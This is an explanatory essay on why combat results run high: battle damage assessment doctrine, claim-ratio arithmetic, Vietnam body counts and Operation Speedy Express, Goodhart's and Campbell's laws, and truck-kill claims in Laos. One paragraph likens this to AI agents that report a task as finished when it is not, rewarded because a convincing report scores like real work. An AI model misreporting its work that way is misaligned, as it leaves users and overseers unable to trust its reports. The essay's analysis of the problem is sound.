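# Overclaimed combat results: Vietnam body counts, Gulf War Scud hunts, Kosovo tank kills, and the parallel with AI agents

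## How combat results are counted and why counts run high

The first reports of what an attack achieved usually come from the people who carried it out. A bomber crew reports trucks destroyed, an infantry patrol reports enemy dead, and a headquarters adds up the reports. When the totals could be checked later, the evidence often supported far fewer results. The best-known disputes concern the "body count" of enemy dead in Vietnam, the truck-mounted Scud missile launchers that Iraq hid from Western aircraft in 1991, and the Serbian tanks that NATO pilots believed they had destroyed in Kosovo in 1999.

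Commanders once depended less on reports. Diehl and Sloan note in *Battle Damage Assessment* that early assessments were simple because a battle occupied a small space and a short time, so a commander could watch it unfold. Once fighting spread beyond one person's view, commanders needed others to report what they could not see.

The reporter is the person, unit or machine that did the work and gives the first account of it. Each result in that account is a claim. The assessor judges afterwards what the reporter achieved. Overclaiming means reporting more results than were achieved, whether the reporter lied or made an honest mistake, such as taking a flash for a kill. The claim ratio is the number of claimed results divided by the number that later evidence supports, so a ratio of 3 means three claims for every confirmed result. The best evidence of actual results usually comes from a ground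 survey, an on-site inspection of strike sites after the fighting.

### From the attack to the press briefing

A pilot might drop a guided bomb on a tank under some trees, see a flash and a column of smoke, and turn for home. No friendly troops are close enough to inspect the target, so at that point any judgment about the result rests on the flash, the smoke and what the pilot believes they mean.

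After landing, the crew files a mission report. Under *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, the U.S. Air Force's manual on choosing and assessing targets, the unit's intelligence and operations staff then use the report and the weapon's video to estimate how far the mission succeeded. The unit turns the description into a number, such as one tank destroyed, and adds it to the day's tally. Infantry units do the same when a patrol leader radios a figure for enemy dead to the company and the company passes a sum to the battalion.

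The unit's results go up to the air operations center, the headquarters that plans and directs the air campaign, and feed every broader judgment above it. A cell of analysts collates them and makes the official battle damage assessment (BDA), an estimate of what a strike did to a target, its function and the enemy system it belongs to. BDA is mainly the job of intelligence staff, but they are not fully separate from the people reporting the results. In the student guide for their targeting school, the Joint Chiefs of Staff list the sources for judging physical damage as mission reports, cockpit video, accounts from ground troops and artillery observers, intercepted signals, overhead images and informants. The first three come from the forces that made the attack or helped direct it. The guide also acknowledges that initial reports usually rest on a single source and mostly on what somebody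 saw.

Checking a strike also takes reconnaissance aircraft and analysts. The Air Force has a limited number of both, and finding new targets or warning of enemy attacks may take priority. Its manual therefore suggests asking for quick feedback on only a few high-priority targets. For a single tank under trees, the pilot's account may be the only evidence headquarters ever gets.

When a commander needs an answer before any evidence has arrived, analysts can enter an estimate based on the weapon's known reliability and accuracy. If ten bombs each have an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, the estimate is eight targets destroyed. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs treat these estimates as placeholders. The Air Force allows them only for weapons with certified test data and generally does not use them for high-priority targets, while the Joint Chiefs tell analysts to mark them "possible".

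"Possible" is the lowest of three confidence grades. "Confirmed" means at least 95 percent confidence, "probable" means more than 50 percent, and "possible" means less. The grades are sensible, but counting each graded kill as a full kill inflates the total. Suppose a headquarters has 100 "probable" kills, each with a 60 percent chance of being real. The best estimate is 60 real kills. An officer who reports 100 overstates the result by two thirds, even if the analysts graded every case correctly.

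The figure announced to the public comes last in the counting process. Just Security's *What Counts as a Win*, an analysis of how governments announce strike results, attributes part of the problem to commanders using an assessment to decide whether to strike again, while political leaders look to it for proof of strength. Timing makes this worse, because confirming what a strike did often takes weeks and the press conference may be the next day. Officials then have mainly first reports to draw on, and these are the most likely to rest on one source. The Air Force warns that numbers, because they seem so certain, can "take on a life of their own" and lead to actions that serve no objective. It sometimes prefers a looser measure, such as certain enemy armoured units offering no more than platoon-sized resistance before a given day.

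### What "destroyed" can mean

US joint doctrine, the common rules for all the American services, divides damage into three levels. One is physical damage, meaning what blast, fragments or fire did to the thing the weapon hit. Analysts can often judge it from images or video. "No damage" and "destroyed" are easy to define, but the Joint Chiefs concede that the grades in between take subjective judgment. Buildings can have light, moderate or severe damage. Armoured vehicles have only one intermediate grade, "damaged", which can cover both a tank that a mechanic could repair in an afternoon and one that needs a factory. Analysts also have to consider whether the enemy has hidden or faked damage.

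Functional damage is the loss of the target's ability to do its job. A small hole in a power station's control room may shut it down, while a hole in the roof may not affect its operation. *The Continued Evolution of Air Force Targeting* (Smith, 2025) describes the basic method of BDA as comparing data from before and after the strike. The earlier data matters a great deal for functional damage because analysts need to know which parts the target cannot work without and how much it normally produced. They also have to estimate how long repairs will take. They mostly infer all this from the physical damage and any other intelligence, which the Joint Chiefs say is often limited.

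Target system damage is damage to a whole network, such as an air defence system or a fuel supply. Destroying six radars out of forty may cripple the network or barely matter, depending on which six and whether the rest can cover for them. National intelligence agencies usually make this judgment by combining the reports on individual targets.

Each level of assessment takes longer than the one before. The Air Force expects a first report, covering physical damage and an early view of function, to be drafted one to two hours after information becomes available and sent out within about a day. Because those times run from when the information arrives, a week of cloud over the target can delay the report by a week. A second report follows if further sources significantly change the first. Assessing the whole target system typically takes weeks to months.

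While they wait, officials rely on indicators, which are observable things, such as a fire or a fall in enemy launches, that people take as signs of damage. The Joint Chiefs want analysts to choose indicators before a strike, deciding which change in activity a sensor should look for and what that change would reveal about the target. Indicators can mislead when officials use them in place of an assessment. *Don’t Count Launches* (Grieco, 2026) gives an example from the American air campaign against Iran in March 2026. Ten days in, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Dan Caine, told reporters that Iranian launches of one-way attack drones had fallen by 83 percent, and presented the fall as a sign that the strikes were dismantling Iran's ability to threaten the Gulf. But launches would also fall if Iran were saving drones for a larger salvo, holding them for a fight over the Strait of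 Hormuz, or settling into a slower rate for a long war.

Grieco accepts that the strikes probably did real harm and that the fall in launches mattered for operations, but objects to using a count of Iran's launches to show what it could still do. Judging its remaining capability requires evidence that would look different if launches had fallen for other reasons, such as images of wrecked stockpiles or a sound estimate of how many drones remained.

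### How honest reports add up to a false total

Suppose every crew is honest, nobody rewards high counts and the enemy builds no decoys. The total can still come out far too high.

Suppose crews make 1,000 attacks and 100 destroy the target. The crews recognise 90 of these successes and miss the other 10, perhaps because smoke hid the result. They also mistake 20 percent of the 900 failures for kills, because a near miss throws up much the same flash and dust as a hit. These 180 false claims bring the total to 270 reported kills against 100 real ones, a claim ratio of 2.7.

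These crews judge 810 of the 1,000 attacks correctly. But there are nine times as many failures to misread as successes to miss, so false claims outnumber missed successes. Only 90 of the 270 claims are true, or one in three. On the joint scale, a claim with no other evidence would therefore rate no better than "possible", however sure the crew felt.

The calculation works for any numbers. Let *p* be the share of attacks that destroy the target, *r* the share of those successes that crews recognise, and *m* the share of failures that they mistake for kills. Then

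claim ratio = *r* + *m* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

In the example this is 0.9 + 0.2 × 9, or 2.7. The last fraction is the number of failures per success, and it grows very quickly as successes become rare. Keeping the crews exactly as good as before and changing only the success rate gives the following results:

| Targets destroyed in 1,000 attacks | True claims | False claims | Total claims | Claim ratio |
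|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 720 | 40 | 760 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 450 | 100 | 550 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 90 | 180 | 270 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 18 | 196 | 214 | 10.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 | none |

The number of claimed kills is about right or slightly low when attacks usually work, but nearly all claims are mistakes when attacks rarely work. The last row is the most troubling for a commander, because a campaign that destroys nothing still produces 200 reported kills.

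Total claims also become a poor guide to changes in real results. Between the third and fourth rows, real results fall by 80 percent but claims fall by only about 20 percent. A headquarters that knows its crews overclaim may reduce every total by the same proportion, using a discount factor. If it learned from the third row to divide claims by 2.7, it would turn the 214 claims in the fourth row into 79 kills, about four times the real number. A fixed discount is accurate only if the success rate hasn't changed since the headquarters calculated it.

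The 20 percent error rate is invented, and better cameras or stricter rules would lower it. At 5 percent, the original example yields 135 claims and a ratio of 1.35, which most commanders would accept. But with 20 successes in 1,000, crews with the same error rate would still claim more than three times as many successes as they had. In practice the error rate probably rises when successes become rare, because some of what makes small, hidden or moving targets hard to hit also makes them hard to see. Decoys, loose counting rules and rewards for high counts raise it further.

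Double claims also add to the total. Suppose that in 30 of the 900 failed attacks, the crew missed a vehicle that another crew destroyed in the same minute. All 30 crews look back, see a burning vehicle and claim it. Six of them would have claimed a kill anyway at the ordinary 20 percent rate, so the total rises by 24, to 294. Each crew correctly reports a burning vehicle, but the total is still wrong because it counts reports instead of vehicles. The same error occurs when a crew bombs and claims a vehicle destroyed the day before.

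A clerk can catch some double counting by matching reports that refer to the same target, which is far easier for a bridge than for a truck. The US military gives fixed installations a unique number in a shared register, so two reports on one bridge carry the same number. Two reports of one truck can easily look like two trucks because, according to the Air Force, it is usually not feasible to give mobile targets these numbers, and some systems in the field cannot exchange data with the main targeting database.

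The true figure is also uncertain. The example gives the number of targets destroyed as 100, but a real assessor has to find it out, and the Joint Chiefs warn that evidence at many strike sites is perishable. The enemy may tow away wrecks for parts or scrap. If a ground survey found only 60 of the 100 destroyed vehicles, the claim ratio would be 4.5 instead of 2.7, and the crews would look worse than they were. A high ratio can therefore reflect a poor survey as well as poor reporting, and people who defend disputed counts often make this argument.

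This arithmetic does not depend on the reporter being human, and AI agents also report on their own work. An AI agent is a language model, a program that generates text and code, set up to carry out tasks in many steps with software tools. Asked to repair a faulty program, it will typically finish with a message that the repair works, and a busy user may check nothing else. Developers train such models partly with a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. If a convincing report of a finished task scores as well as a finished task, training will favour both.

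## The Vietnam body count

*No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) describes how Allied commanders in Normandy in 1944 judged their progress by the troops they had ashore, the territory they held and the number of Germans they killed, wounded or captured. The American ground troops who arrived in South Vietnam in 1965 had no front line to advance. They fought North Vietnamese regulars and the Viet Cong, southern communist forces that ranged from full-time battalions to part-time village guerrillas. Holding ground for a week was little evidence of progress, because the enemy could return once the Americans left.

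Washington never let the army launch large ground invasions of North Vietnam or Laos. Moïse explains in *The War in Numbers* that the military therefore placed much of its hope in attrition, killing enemy soldiers faster than the communists could replace them. If this went on long enough, enemy strength would shrink until the communists saw no chance of winning. Officers called the moment when losses overtook replacements the "crossover point".

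In February 1966, at a conference in Honolulu, officials gave a list of goals for the year to General William Westmoreland, who led Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon. One goal was to inflict losses as fast as the enemy could replace them. *A Study of Strategic Lessons Learned in Vietnam* (1980), which the US Army commissioned from the BDM Corporation, compares that list with the one Westmoreland gave his senior commanders in July. At Honolulu, raising the share of the population living in secure areas came first and inflicting losses came sixth. In July, losses came second and the secure population fifth. The study suggests the change may have been innocent, because South Vietnam's government had the main responsibility for securing the population and Westmoreland was speaking to American officers. Still, those officers would have learned from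 the list that their own job was to inflict losses.

To know whether the crossover point was near, MACV needed to know the enemy's losses, its new troops and its total strength, a figure that MACV and the CIA disputed in 1967. MACV estimated losses mainly from the body counts that units reported after each fight.

### How a unit arrived at a number

In the simplest case, troops walked over the ground after a fight and counted the enemy dead. Often they could not, because the enemy had carried bodies away or the fighting made it too dangerous to spread out and search. Artillery and aircraft also killed people in places that no American visited afterwards. A unit that could not make a full count could report only the bodies it saw, or it could report an estimate as though it had counted.

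Two units could also claim the same body. In 1970, an officer told an Army study team about almost coming to blows with an adviser to the South Vietnamese army over a severed arm, because whoever kept it would get credit for the kill.

Many guerrillas wore no uniform, so a dead villager and a dead fighter could look alike. According to Moïse, officers commonly exaggerated by counting civilians caught in crossfire as enemy troops or by making figures up. Robert Gard, a retired general, said in an interview for Ken Burns and Lynn Novick's documentary *The Vietnam War* that if the body count is the measure of success, people tend to count every body as an enemy soldier.

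H. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the American-led forces in the 1991 Gulf War, had earlier led a battalion in Vietnam. In 1991 he described being pressed to invent body counts there. After a battle, people would radio him for his body count, and he would answer that he didn't know. "Well, make one up," they would say, because they had to report something. Eventually he would give a figure such as 250 to make them stop asking. He said that he and other officers all knew they had lied.

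MACV then added to the reported dead, assuming that for every 100 known dead, another 28 enemy soldiers would die of their wounds after leaving the battlefield or be permanently disabled. By 1967 it had raised the 28 to 35. The idea was reasonable, since wounded soldiers do die later, but the adjustment multiplied any error in the count. If 40 of 100 reported dead were false, headquarters would record 135 losses at the later rate, and 54 of them would come from the false reports. The change from 28 to 35 also raised estimated losses by more than 5 percent for the same body count.

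### What a high count earned

Army officers generally commanded units in the field for only six or twelve months. In that time they had to earn a good efficiency report, the superior's written evaluation on which promotion depended. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, argues that these short tours made the body count especially attractive. Rebuilding a district or winning support for the government took years, and a successor would get the credit. But an officer could produce enemy dead, or at least report them, before leaving.

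The BDM Corporation found that in many organisations a unit's standing in the body count strongly influenced its officers' efficiency reports and its share of combat support, such as artillery and aircraft. A commander who reported low numbers therefore risked a weaker evaluation and less help in the next fight, which gave even conscientious officers a reason to overstate the count.

Commanders who reported honestly were at a disadvantage if neighbouring commanders exaggerated. A battalion that reported its true count of 20 would look like a failure beside one that turned 20 into 60. The superior comparing them usually had no way to check either number and often had a superior of his own asking for results. A major who answered the Army's 1970 questionnaire described the same problem with figures for soldiers absent without leave, saying that the honest commander got into trouble and the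 dishonest one was promoted. Over several years this also affects who is in charge, because the officers who do well under such a system go on to evaluate the next group.

### What officers told the Army and Kinnard

In April 1970 Westmoreland, by then the Army's Chief of Staff, ordered a study of the officer corps' professional standards. The US Army War College's *Study on Military Professionalism* (1970) took about ten weeks and drew on questionnaires from 415 officers, about 250 of whom also joined group discussions. Judges sorted the written answers by theme and counted how many officers raised each one. The most common complaint was the distortion of reports, which 189 of the 415 mentioned. Selfish and ambitious behaviour came second, with 166.

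The figure of 189 covers complaints about false reporting of every kind, so it does not show that nearly half the officers complained about body counts. Officers most often cited the efficiency report, which superiors routinely inflated, and the body count was one of several other examples. The sample also leaned towards well-educated officers whom the Army had selected for advancement, and the study team said it did not statistically represent the whole corps.

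The discussions contain the more specific evidence. One team reported that body counts provoked one of the most violent reactions it met, particularly from young combat officers just back from Vietnam. The officers described quotas, and superiors who sent them back to count again because the day's total was too low. They said some units kept captured rifles to place beside unarmed bodies in case a reporter accused them of shooting a civilian. The team did not investigate these accounts of what officers had seen or heard. But officers at different posts raised the same themes in discussion that others raised in anonymous writing, so it is less likely that a few angry speakers had swayed a room.

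In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had become a political scientist, sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in South Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, promising them anonymity. Jones, a fellow of the Army War College, reports that 64 percent completed it, or about 111 generals. Of these, 61 percent said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55 percent called the kill ratio, the number of enemy dead for each American or allied death, a misleading way to estimate progress.

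That 61 percent is about 68 generals. Even if every general who didn't respond would have defended the counts, roughly two in five of all those surveyed thought the counts were often inflated. Generals had little reason to discredit a system they had helped to run, although by 1974 some may have wanted to distance themselves from an unpopular war. The survey covered only how often counts were inflated, not by how much. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes some of the written comments, including one that links the inflation to fear of losing a command: "Many commanders resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief."

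### Operation Speedy Express

The most disputed body count of the war came from the Mekong Delta, the crowded farming region south of Saigon. The 9th Infantry Division, under Major General Julian Ewell, ran Operation Speedy Express there from December 1968 to May 1969 and reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters. Journalist Nick Turse's *A My Lai a Month* puts American deaths at 267 and captured weapons at 748.

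That is 41 reported enemy dead for every American killed, and almost 15 for every weapon captured. A captured rifle is harder to invent than a body, and Moïse notes that in the early 1960s the figures for captured weapons were much more reliable than those for enemy casualties. If the dead were mostly armed fighters, the division should have found far more weapons.

The division's explanation was that troops had made many of the kills at night or from helicopters, when nobody could search the ground, and that many guerrillas carried no weapon of their own. Both reasons are plausible for some of the dead, but they would have to account for a great many, and Turse writes that the guerrillas were known to be well armed.

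The kill ratio also rose during the operation, from 24 to 1 in the first month to 68 to 1 in March and 134 to 1 in April, according to a book excerpt on Bookmate. By April the 9th Division accounted for a third of the enemy dead claimed by the eight divisions that the Pentagon was tracking. Ewell credited better tactics, but a more than fivefold increase in a few months could also mean that the division had widened its definition of an enemy.

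Several journalists came to believe that many of the dead were civilians. According to an encyclopedia article at Knowledge (XXG), the Army's inspector general later estimated that there may have been 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. If all of those people died and the division counted them as enemy, that would be 46 to 64 percent of the reported total. The estimate is rough, and some of the casualties may have been wounded or left out of the count. The same article quotes David Hackworth, who commanded one of the division's battalions, as saying that "a lot of innocent Vietnamese civilians got slaughtered" because Ewell and his colleague Ira Hunt wanted the highest count in the land.

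Officials in charge of pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under the South Vietnamese government's control, were furious at Ewell's methods. Askonas reports that they believed the operation had undone years of work. General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's successor, then gave Ewell a higher command, and other officers in Vietnam could see that the man with the highest count had been promoted.

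### Whether the total was wrong

Some historians accept everything above about false reports but still reject the conclusion that the United States greatly overstated the communists' losses.

Moïse calls the body counts wildly exaggerated but thinks the overall figure for communist losses may have been about right. He argues that fewer than half of the communist soldiers who died can have died where American or South Vietnamese troops could see and count them. Bombs and shells killed people nobody looked for, disease killed others, and comrades carried bodies away. He thinks these uncounted deaths at least roughly balanced the falsely reported ones, and perhaps outnumbered them.

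Askonas defends the total on other grounds. He draws on the later book version of Daddis's study, which set out to correct the idea that the Army simply counted corpses. MACV collected more than 180 measures and, Askonas says, Westmoreland knew the weaknesses of the body count. Small infantry patrols inflated their numbers, but the largest share of the claimed dead came from artillery and bombing, where staff assessed results more cautiously. Askonas compares the claims with what is now known of North Vietnamese casualties and puts the error at no more than 15 or 20 percent.

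The part about artillery and bombing is hard to accept. The BDM Corporation calls the figures for enemy killed by air particularly inaccurate, and reports that General William Momyer, who commanded the Seventh Air Force, stopped using them after repeated challenges from the press. Moïse says that troops could seldom inspect the areas that bombs and shells had hit. Careful estimates were also impossible for some of the night artillery fire. When Kinnard took over an artillery command in 1969, he asked to meet whoever chose the intelligence targets for night firing, and a lieutenant showed him on a map how he picked points at random.

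Askonas could still be right about the total if Moïse is right about the uncounted dead. The best available check is the communist side's own figure. In 1995 Hanoi announced that 1.1 million of its fighters had died between 1954 and 1975. An official Vietnamese history from 2015, which Moïse cites, gives the same number of dead and adds 300,000 missing. The United States claimed that 851,000 communist soldiers died by hostile action between 1965 and 1972.

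These numbers cover different years, and Hanoi's probably includes deaths from disease. If 60 percent of the 1.1 million died in combat in those eight years, the true figure was 660,000 and the American claim was 29 percent too high. If 75 percent of the dead and missing combined did, the true figure was 1,050,000 and the claim was 19 percent too low. The 60 and 75 percent shares are guesses. Hanoi's total is compatible with Askonas's limit, but also with larger errors. Moïse notes that Hanoi's figures are round enough to suggest rough estimates, and says only that they are not obviously inconsistent with the American claim.

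Pentagon analysts believed at the time that the body count should be cut by about 30 percent. In his 1978 book *America in Vietnam*, the political scientist Guenter Lewy applied that cut to the American total of about 950,000 enemy dead for 1965 to 1974. He then assumed that a third of the remaining dead were civilians, which left about 444,000 communist soldiers.

The two calculations correct for different things, so this contradicts Moïse less than it appears to. The 30 percent discount removes false claims but adds nothing for deaths that nobody saw. If 30 percent of the 851,000 claims were false, about 255,000 uncounted deaths would bring the total back to 851,000. The disagreement is over how many people died unseen, which nobody can determine from the surviving American records.

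### Why a correct total would not help a commander

Even if Moïse is right and the errors cancelled exactly, a headquarters would have had almost no use for the individual reports. For example, one battalion might fight near villages under heavy pressure to report high numbers, while another directs air strikes onto a jungle trail that nobody can inspect.

| | Real dead counted | False claims | Total claimed | Real dead uncounted | Total killed |
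|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village battalion | 40 | 60 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Jungle battalion | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 70 |
| Both | 50 | 70 | 120 | 70 | 120 |

The combined claim is exactly right, so the claim ratio is 1. But the reports make the village battalion look five times as effective as the jungle battalion, when it actually killed fewer of the enemy. A general who trusts the reports will promote the wrong commander and send extra helicopters to the wrong place.

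Headquarters cannot correct the counts with a single multiplier, because the right one is 0.5 for the village battalion and 3.5 for the jungle battalion, and it knows neither. The trend can also mislead headquarters. If superiors push harder for numbers next month and the fighting stays the same, the count will rise and the war will seem to be going better.

The cancelling also hides civilian deaths, which is a worse problem than a bad ranking. When a unit counts a dead villager as a guerrilla, and a guerrilla dies unseen in a bombed tunnel, the total for enemy dead is correct, but the record shows one death instead of two and no dead civilian.

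Even a perfect count would have been a poor guide to whether attrition was working. Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's systems analysis office, pointed out that the enemy could lower its losses by attacking less, so high body counts partly reflected its choice to fight. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, wrote in November 1966 that the data showed no prospect of killing enemy soldiers faster than they could be replaced, even with 570,000 American troops. Askonas centres his case on this problem, arguing that Westmoreland's serious mistake was to underestimate how many deaths the enemy would accept and how well it could control its losses.

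### When the count became the goal

Askonas uses Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to explain the inflation in the field. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed the original in 1975, when he observed of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. A high body count was some evidence that a unit had fought well until careers depended on it. After that, it could also mean that the commander wanted promotion, and a reader of the report could not tell which.

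The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in a 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more it will be open to corruption and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. The point about distortion goes beyond Goodhart's law, and Campbell illustrated it with the body count. He argued that the count had created a new military goal of having bodies to count, which competed with older goals such as controlling territory. Senior officers passed the pressure for bodies down to field commanders, and he connected this to the massacre at My Lai in March 1968, when American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers.

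My Lai had other causes too, and Campbell did not test how much the count contributed. His distinction is still useful, because a false number misleads headquarters, while a patrol sent out to find bodies changes the war itself. One of Kinnard's generals shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on body-counting missions.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a measure can do this kind of harm even if nobody lies. They modeled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Rewarding the measurable tasks makes the worker do more of them and, if the tasks compete for the same time and energy, less of everything else.

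A simplified version shows how this works for a battalion commander. Let *h* be the effort he puts into hunting enemy units and *g* the effort he puts into guarding villages. He gains *a* for each unit of hunting, through his evaluation, and *b* for each unit of guarding, which may be only the satisfaction of doing his duty. Suppose the effort costs him (*h*² + *g*²)/2 + *k* × *h* × *g*, where *k* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far one task gets in the way of the other. The amount of guarding that suits him best is then

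*g* = (*b* − *k* × *a*) / (1 − *k*²)

with a minimum of zero. The minus sign in front of *k* × *a* carries the result, because any increase in the reward for hunting reduces guarding. Take *b* = 1 and *k* = 0.5. When the reward for hunting is also 1, he puts 0.67 into each task. At 1.5, hunting rises to 1.33 and guarding falls to 0.33. At 2, he stops guarding altogether. He has reported every body truthfully and cares about the villages exactly as much as before.

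The BDM Corporation concluded that interest in the body count gave countless commanders a reason to go for a big kill, real or feigned, rather than protect a hamlet. Moïse gives a smaller example that did not involve killing. In 1964 American advisers began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched for weapons each month. The patrols moved to crowded waters, where they could search many boats quickly, and away from places where they were more likely to meet the enemy.

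Strategy as well as incentives led American units to neglect the villages. Daddis explains that Westmoreland thought his troops had to break up the large enemy units before pacification could succeed. An officer who chased those units was following the strategy as well as his own interest, and the evidence does not show how much each motive mattered.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cares about work that is hard to measure may do better to weaken the reward for the measurable part, or to give the two kinds of work to different people. The Americans did something like the second in 1967, when they put pacification under a separate organisation, CORDS. Its measure, the Hamlet Evaluation System, graded every known hamlet from A (secure and well governed) to E, with a separate grade for those under Viet Cong control. The share of hamlets graded A, B or C rose from 45 percent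 in January 1968 to 81 percent in January 1970. Part of that gain came from the communists' heavy losses in their 1968 offensives rather than from CORDS.

Career incentives inflated the hamlet grades too. The American and Vietnamese officers who could influence the grades had better careers when their own areas seemed to be improving. Moïse still thinks the grades were probably more realistic than the body count. One reason may be that higher headquarters could not change the American adviser's grade for a hamlet, whereas a superior could send back a battalion's body count for being too low.

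## Counting rules for trucks in Laos and tanks in Kuwait

American aircrews over Laos counted trucks, much as infantry units in South Vietnam counted bodies. Trucks carried most of the cargo on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads, paths and waterways that ran from North Vietnam through the jungle of eastern Laos. When the United States stopped bombing North Vietnam in 1968, it sent more aircraft against the trail in a series of campaigns called Commando Hunt. The roads were busiest in the dry season, from about November to May. For the campaigns' first three dry seasons, the Seventh Air Force, which ran them from Saigon, reported about 6,000, 10,000 and 20,000 trucks destroyed or damaged, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004).

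Truck kills in Laos were hard to verify, although a truck should be easier to count than a guerrilla. Crews attacked mostly at night, from thousands of feet above the forest, and almost never had troops nearby to inspect the result. They saw a flash beside something they believed was a truck, and the total depended on which flashes they counted.

### Finding trucks in the dark

Aircraft dropped about 20,000 battery-powered sensors along the trail. Some picked up engine noise and others ground vibration. Planes overhead relayed the signals to a computer centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where analysts worked out how fast a convoy was moving and where it would be in a few minutes. The sensors could not fix the position of a single truck, so jets using this information scattered bombs over a stretch of road when the convoy was due there.

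These attacks produced very thin evidence. Between July 1970 and March 1971, weather completely hid the results of nearly 40 percent of the strikes on trucks. From October to April, crews reported destroying 338 trucks in 2,586 strikes on moving traffic, and Air Force analysts thought this figure conservative. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), an official Air Force history, quotes Major General Alton Slay, who ran operations for the Seventh Air Force and did not think anyone could prove that the method had killed a single truck. The analysts could still have been right that the count was low, since their complaint was that crews saw too little.

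AC-130 gunship crews made most of the claims. The AC-130 was a transport aircraft with cannon along one side, which it fired while circling its target. It had a low-light television camera, an infrared sensor and a device that could detect a truck's engine from ten miles away. In the 1970–71 dry season, its crews claimed 12,741 of the 20,926 trucks that the whole force reported destroyed or damaged, or 61 percent, so their definition of "destroyed" largely determined the campaign's total.

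### When a hit counted as a kill

From late 1970, AC-130 crews reported a truck destroyed whenever one of their 40 mm shells hit it directly, even if nothing burned or exploded. They reported a truck damaged if a shell landed just short of it. No senior headquarters had ordered this rule, and it is unclear why the crews adopted it.

The counting rule for trucks had some basis. The gunships had just received a new shell with a metal lining that burned on impact, and the Air Force estimated that one direct hit would destroy a truck. Experience also suggested that the shell's fragments did considerable damage from 10 to 30 feet away.

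Near the end of the season the Air Force tested these beliefs at Bien Hoa, an air base near Saigon, by having AC-130s fire at standard American trucks. Near misses did little more than flatten tyres. Direct hits that caused no fire or explosion did not destroy the trucks, and some did only damage that a mechanic could easily repair. Even a truck that burned for a long time was not always a total loss. The Seventh Air Force then told crews to report a truck destroyed only if it exploded or burned after a shell hit it. It also estimated what the gunships would have reported if that rule had applied all season.

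| AC-130 claims, 1970–71 | Destroyed | Damaged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hit counts as destroyed | 10,112 | 2,629 | 12,741 |
| Only a fire or explosion counts as destroyed | 4,595 | 6,137 | 10,732 |

The crews, nights and shells are the same in both rows, but the number of destroyed trucks falls by 55 percent. The headline figure, trucks "destroyed or damaged", falls by only 16 percent because most of the trucks removed from the "destroyed" column moved into "damaged". The Seventh Air Force published the new estimate but did not reduce the claims already reported.

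Some officers seem not to have known which rule was used to produce the figures. Nalty quotes Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing and defended the claims by saying that "if the thing didn't blow or burn" it wasn't a kill. His own crews may have followed that rule, but the AC-130 crews had not.

Crews' reports of secondary explosions and fires, which come from the target's own fuel or cargo after the weapon has gone off, should have raised doubts before the test. In attacks on trucks, crews reported about 22,000 of these in the 1969–70 dry season and about 16,300 in 1970–71, while claims of trucks destroyed or damaged doubled. The number per truck claimed therefore fell from 2.2 to 0.8. Better gunnery could explain some of the drop, if crews needed fewer attacks to stop each truck. But if they were really destroying far more loaded trucks, the number of fires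 and explosions should have increased.

The looser rule does not account for all of the divergence, which appeared before the gunship fleet expanded and its crews began counting every direct hit as a kill. In an October 1970 memorandum for Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, the CIA (1970) noted that reported truck destruction was about 25 percent higher in that year's wet season than in the previous one, while secondary explosions and fires were 25 percent lower. The CIA warned that pilot reports were almost inevitably subject to wide margins of error, and that converting them into tons of lost supplies took arbitrary assumptions and gave results that disagreed with other intelligence.

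### Asking where the trucks came from

The Air Force had already tried to confirm truck kills with photographs. During the 1969–70 season its reconnaissance aircraft tried to photograph the sites of 4,747 claimed kills. They got good pictures of most of them, but analysts could confirm only 171 kills, or 3.6 percent. The commander of the reconnaissance wing allowed for wrong coordinates, wrecks hidden under trees and the enemy's habit of dragging damaged trucks into cover, but he still thought the rate should have been much higher. Interpreters did better with videotape from the gunships. Nalty reports that they could verify up to half of the claimed hits, although explosions tended to blind the cameras and a hit did not necessarily destroy the truck.

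Neither check can give a total, since a kill that nobody photographed may still be a kill. Another approach ignores the strike sites and works from the enemy's stock of trucks. Over any period,

trucks lost = trucks at the start + trucks imported − trucks at the end

An army that keeps buying trucks can lose more in a year than it owned at the start, so sceptics could not disprove the claims just by showing, as they often did, that they exceeded the number of trucks North Vietnam owned. But crews claimed to have destroyed 16,226 trucks in 1970–71, and losses that large would have left a large gap in the fleet unless North Vietnam replaced them. It asked its allies for 5,000 to 6,000 trucks for the following fiscal year. If it received them all and the claims were right, its fleet should have shrunk by more than 10,000. Yet reconnaissance aircraft still photographed many thousands of trucks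 in North Vietnam, and others kept driving through Laos.

Analysts could also use the sensors to estimate how many more trucks entered Laos than returned. For 1970–71 they counted about 4,500 and added 1,500 for trucks that the sensors had missed or that came from stocks already in Laos. On that estimate North Vietnam had to replace about 6,000 trucks, which gives a claim ratio of 2.7 for trucks "destroyed". Under the stricter gunship rule the whole force's total would have been about 10,700 and the ratio 1.8, so the loose rule accounts for a little over half of the excess. Much of the rest may come from counting burned trucks as "destroyed", because North Vietnamese mechanics could repair them or strip them for parts, which made the fleet's losses smaller than the crews reported.

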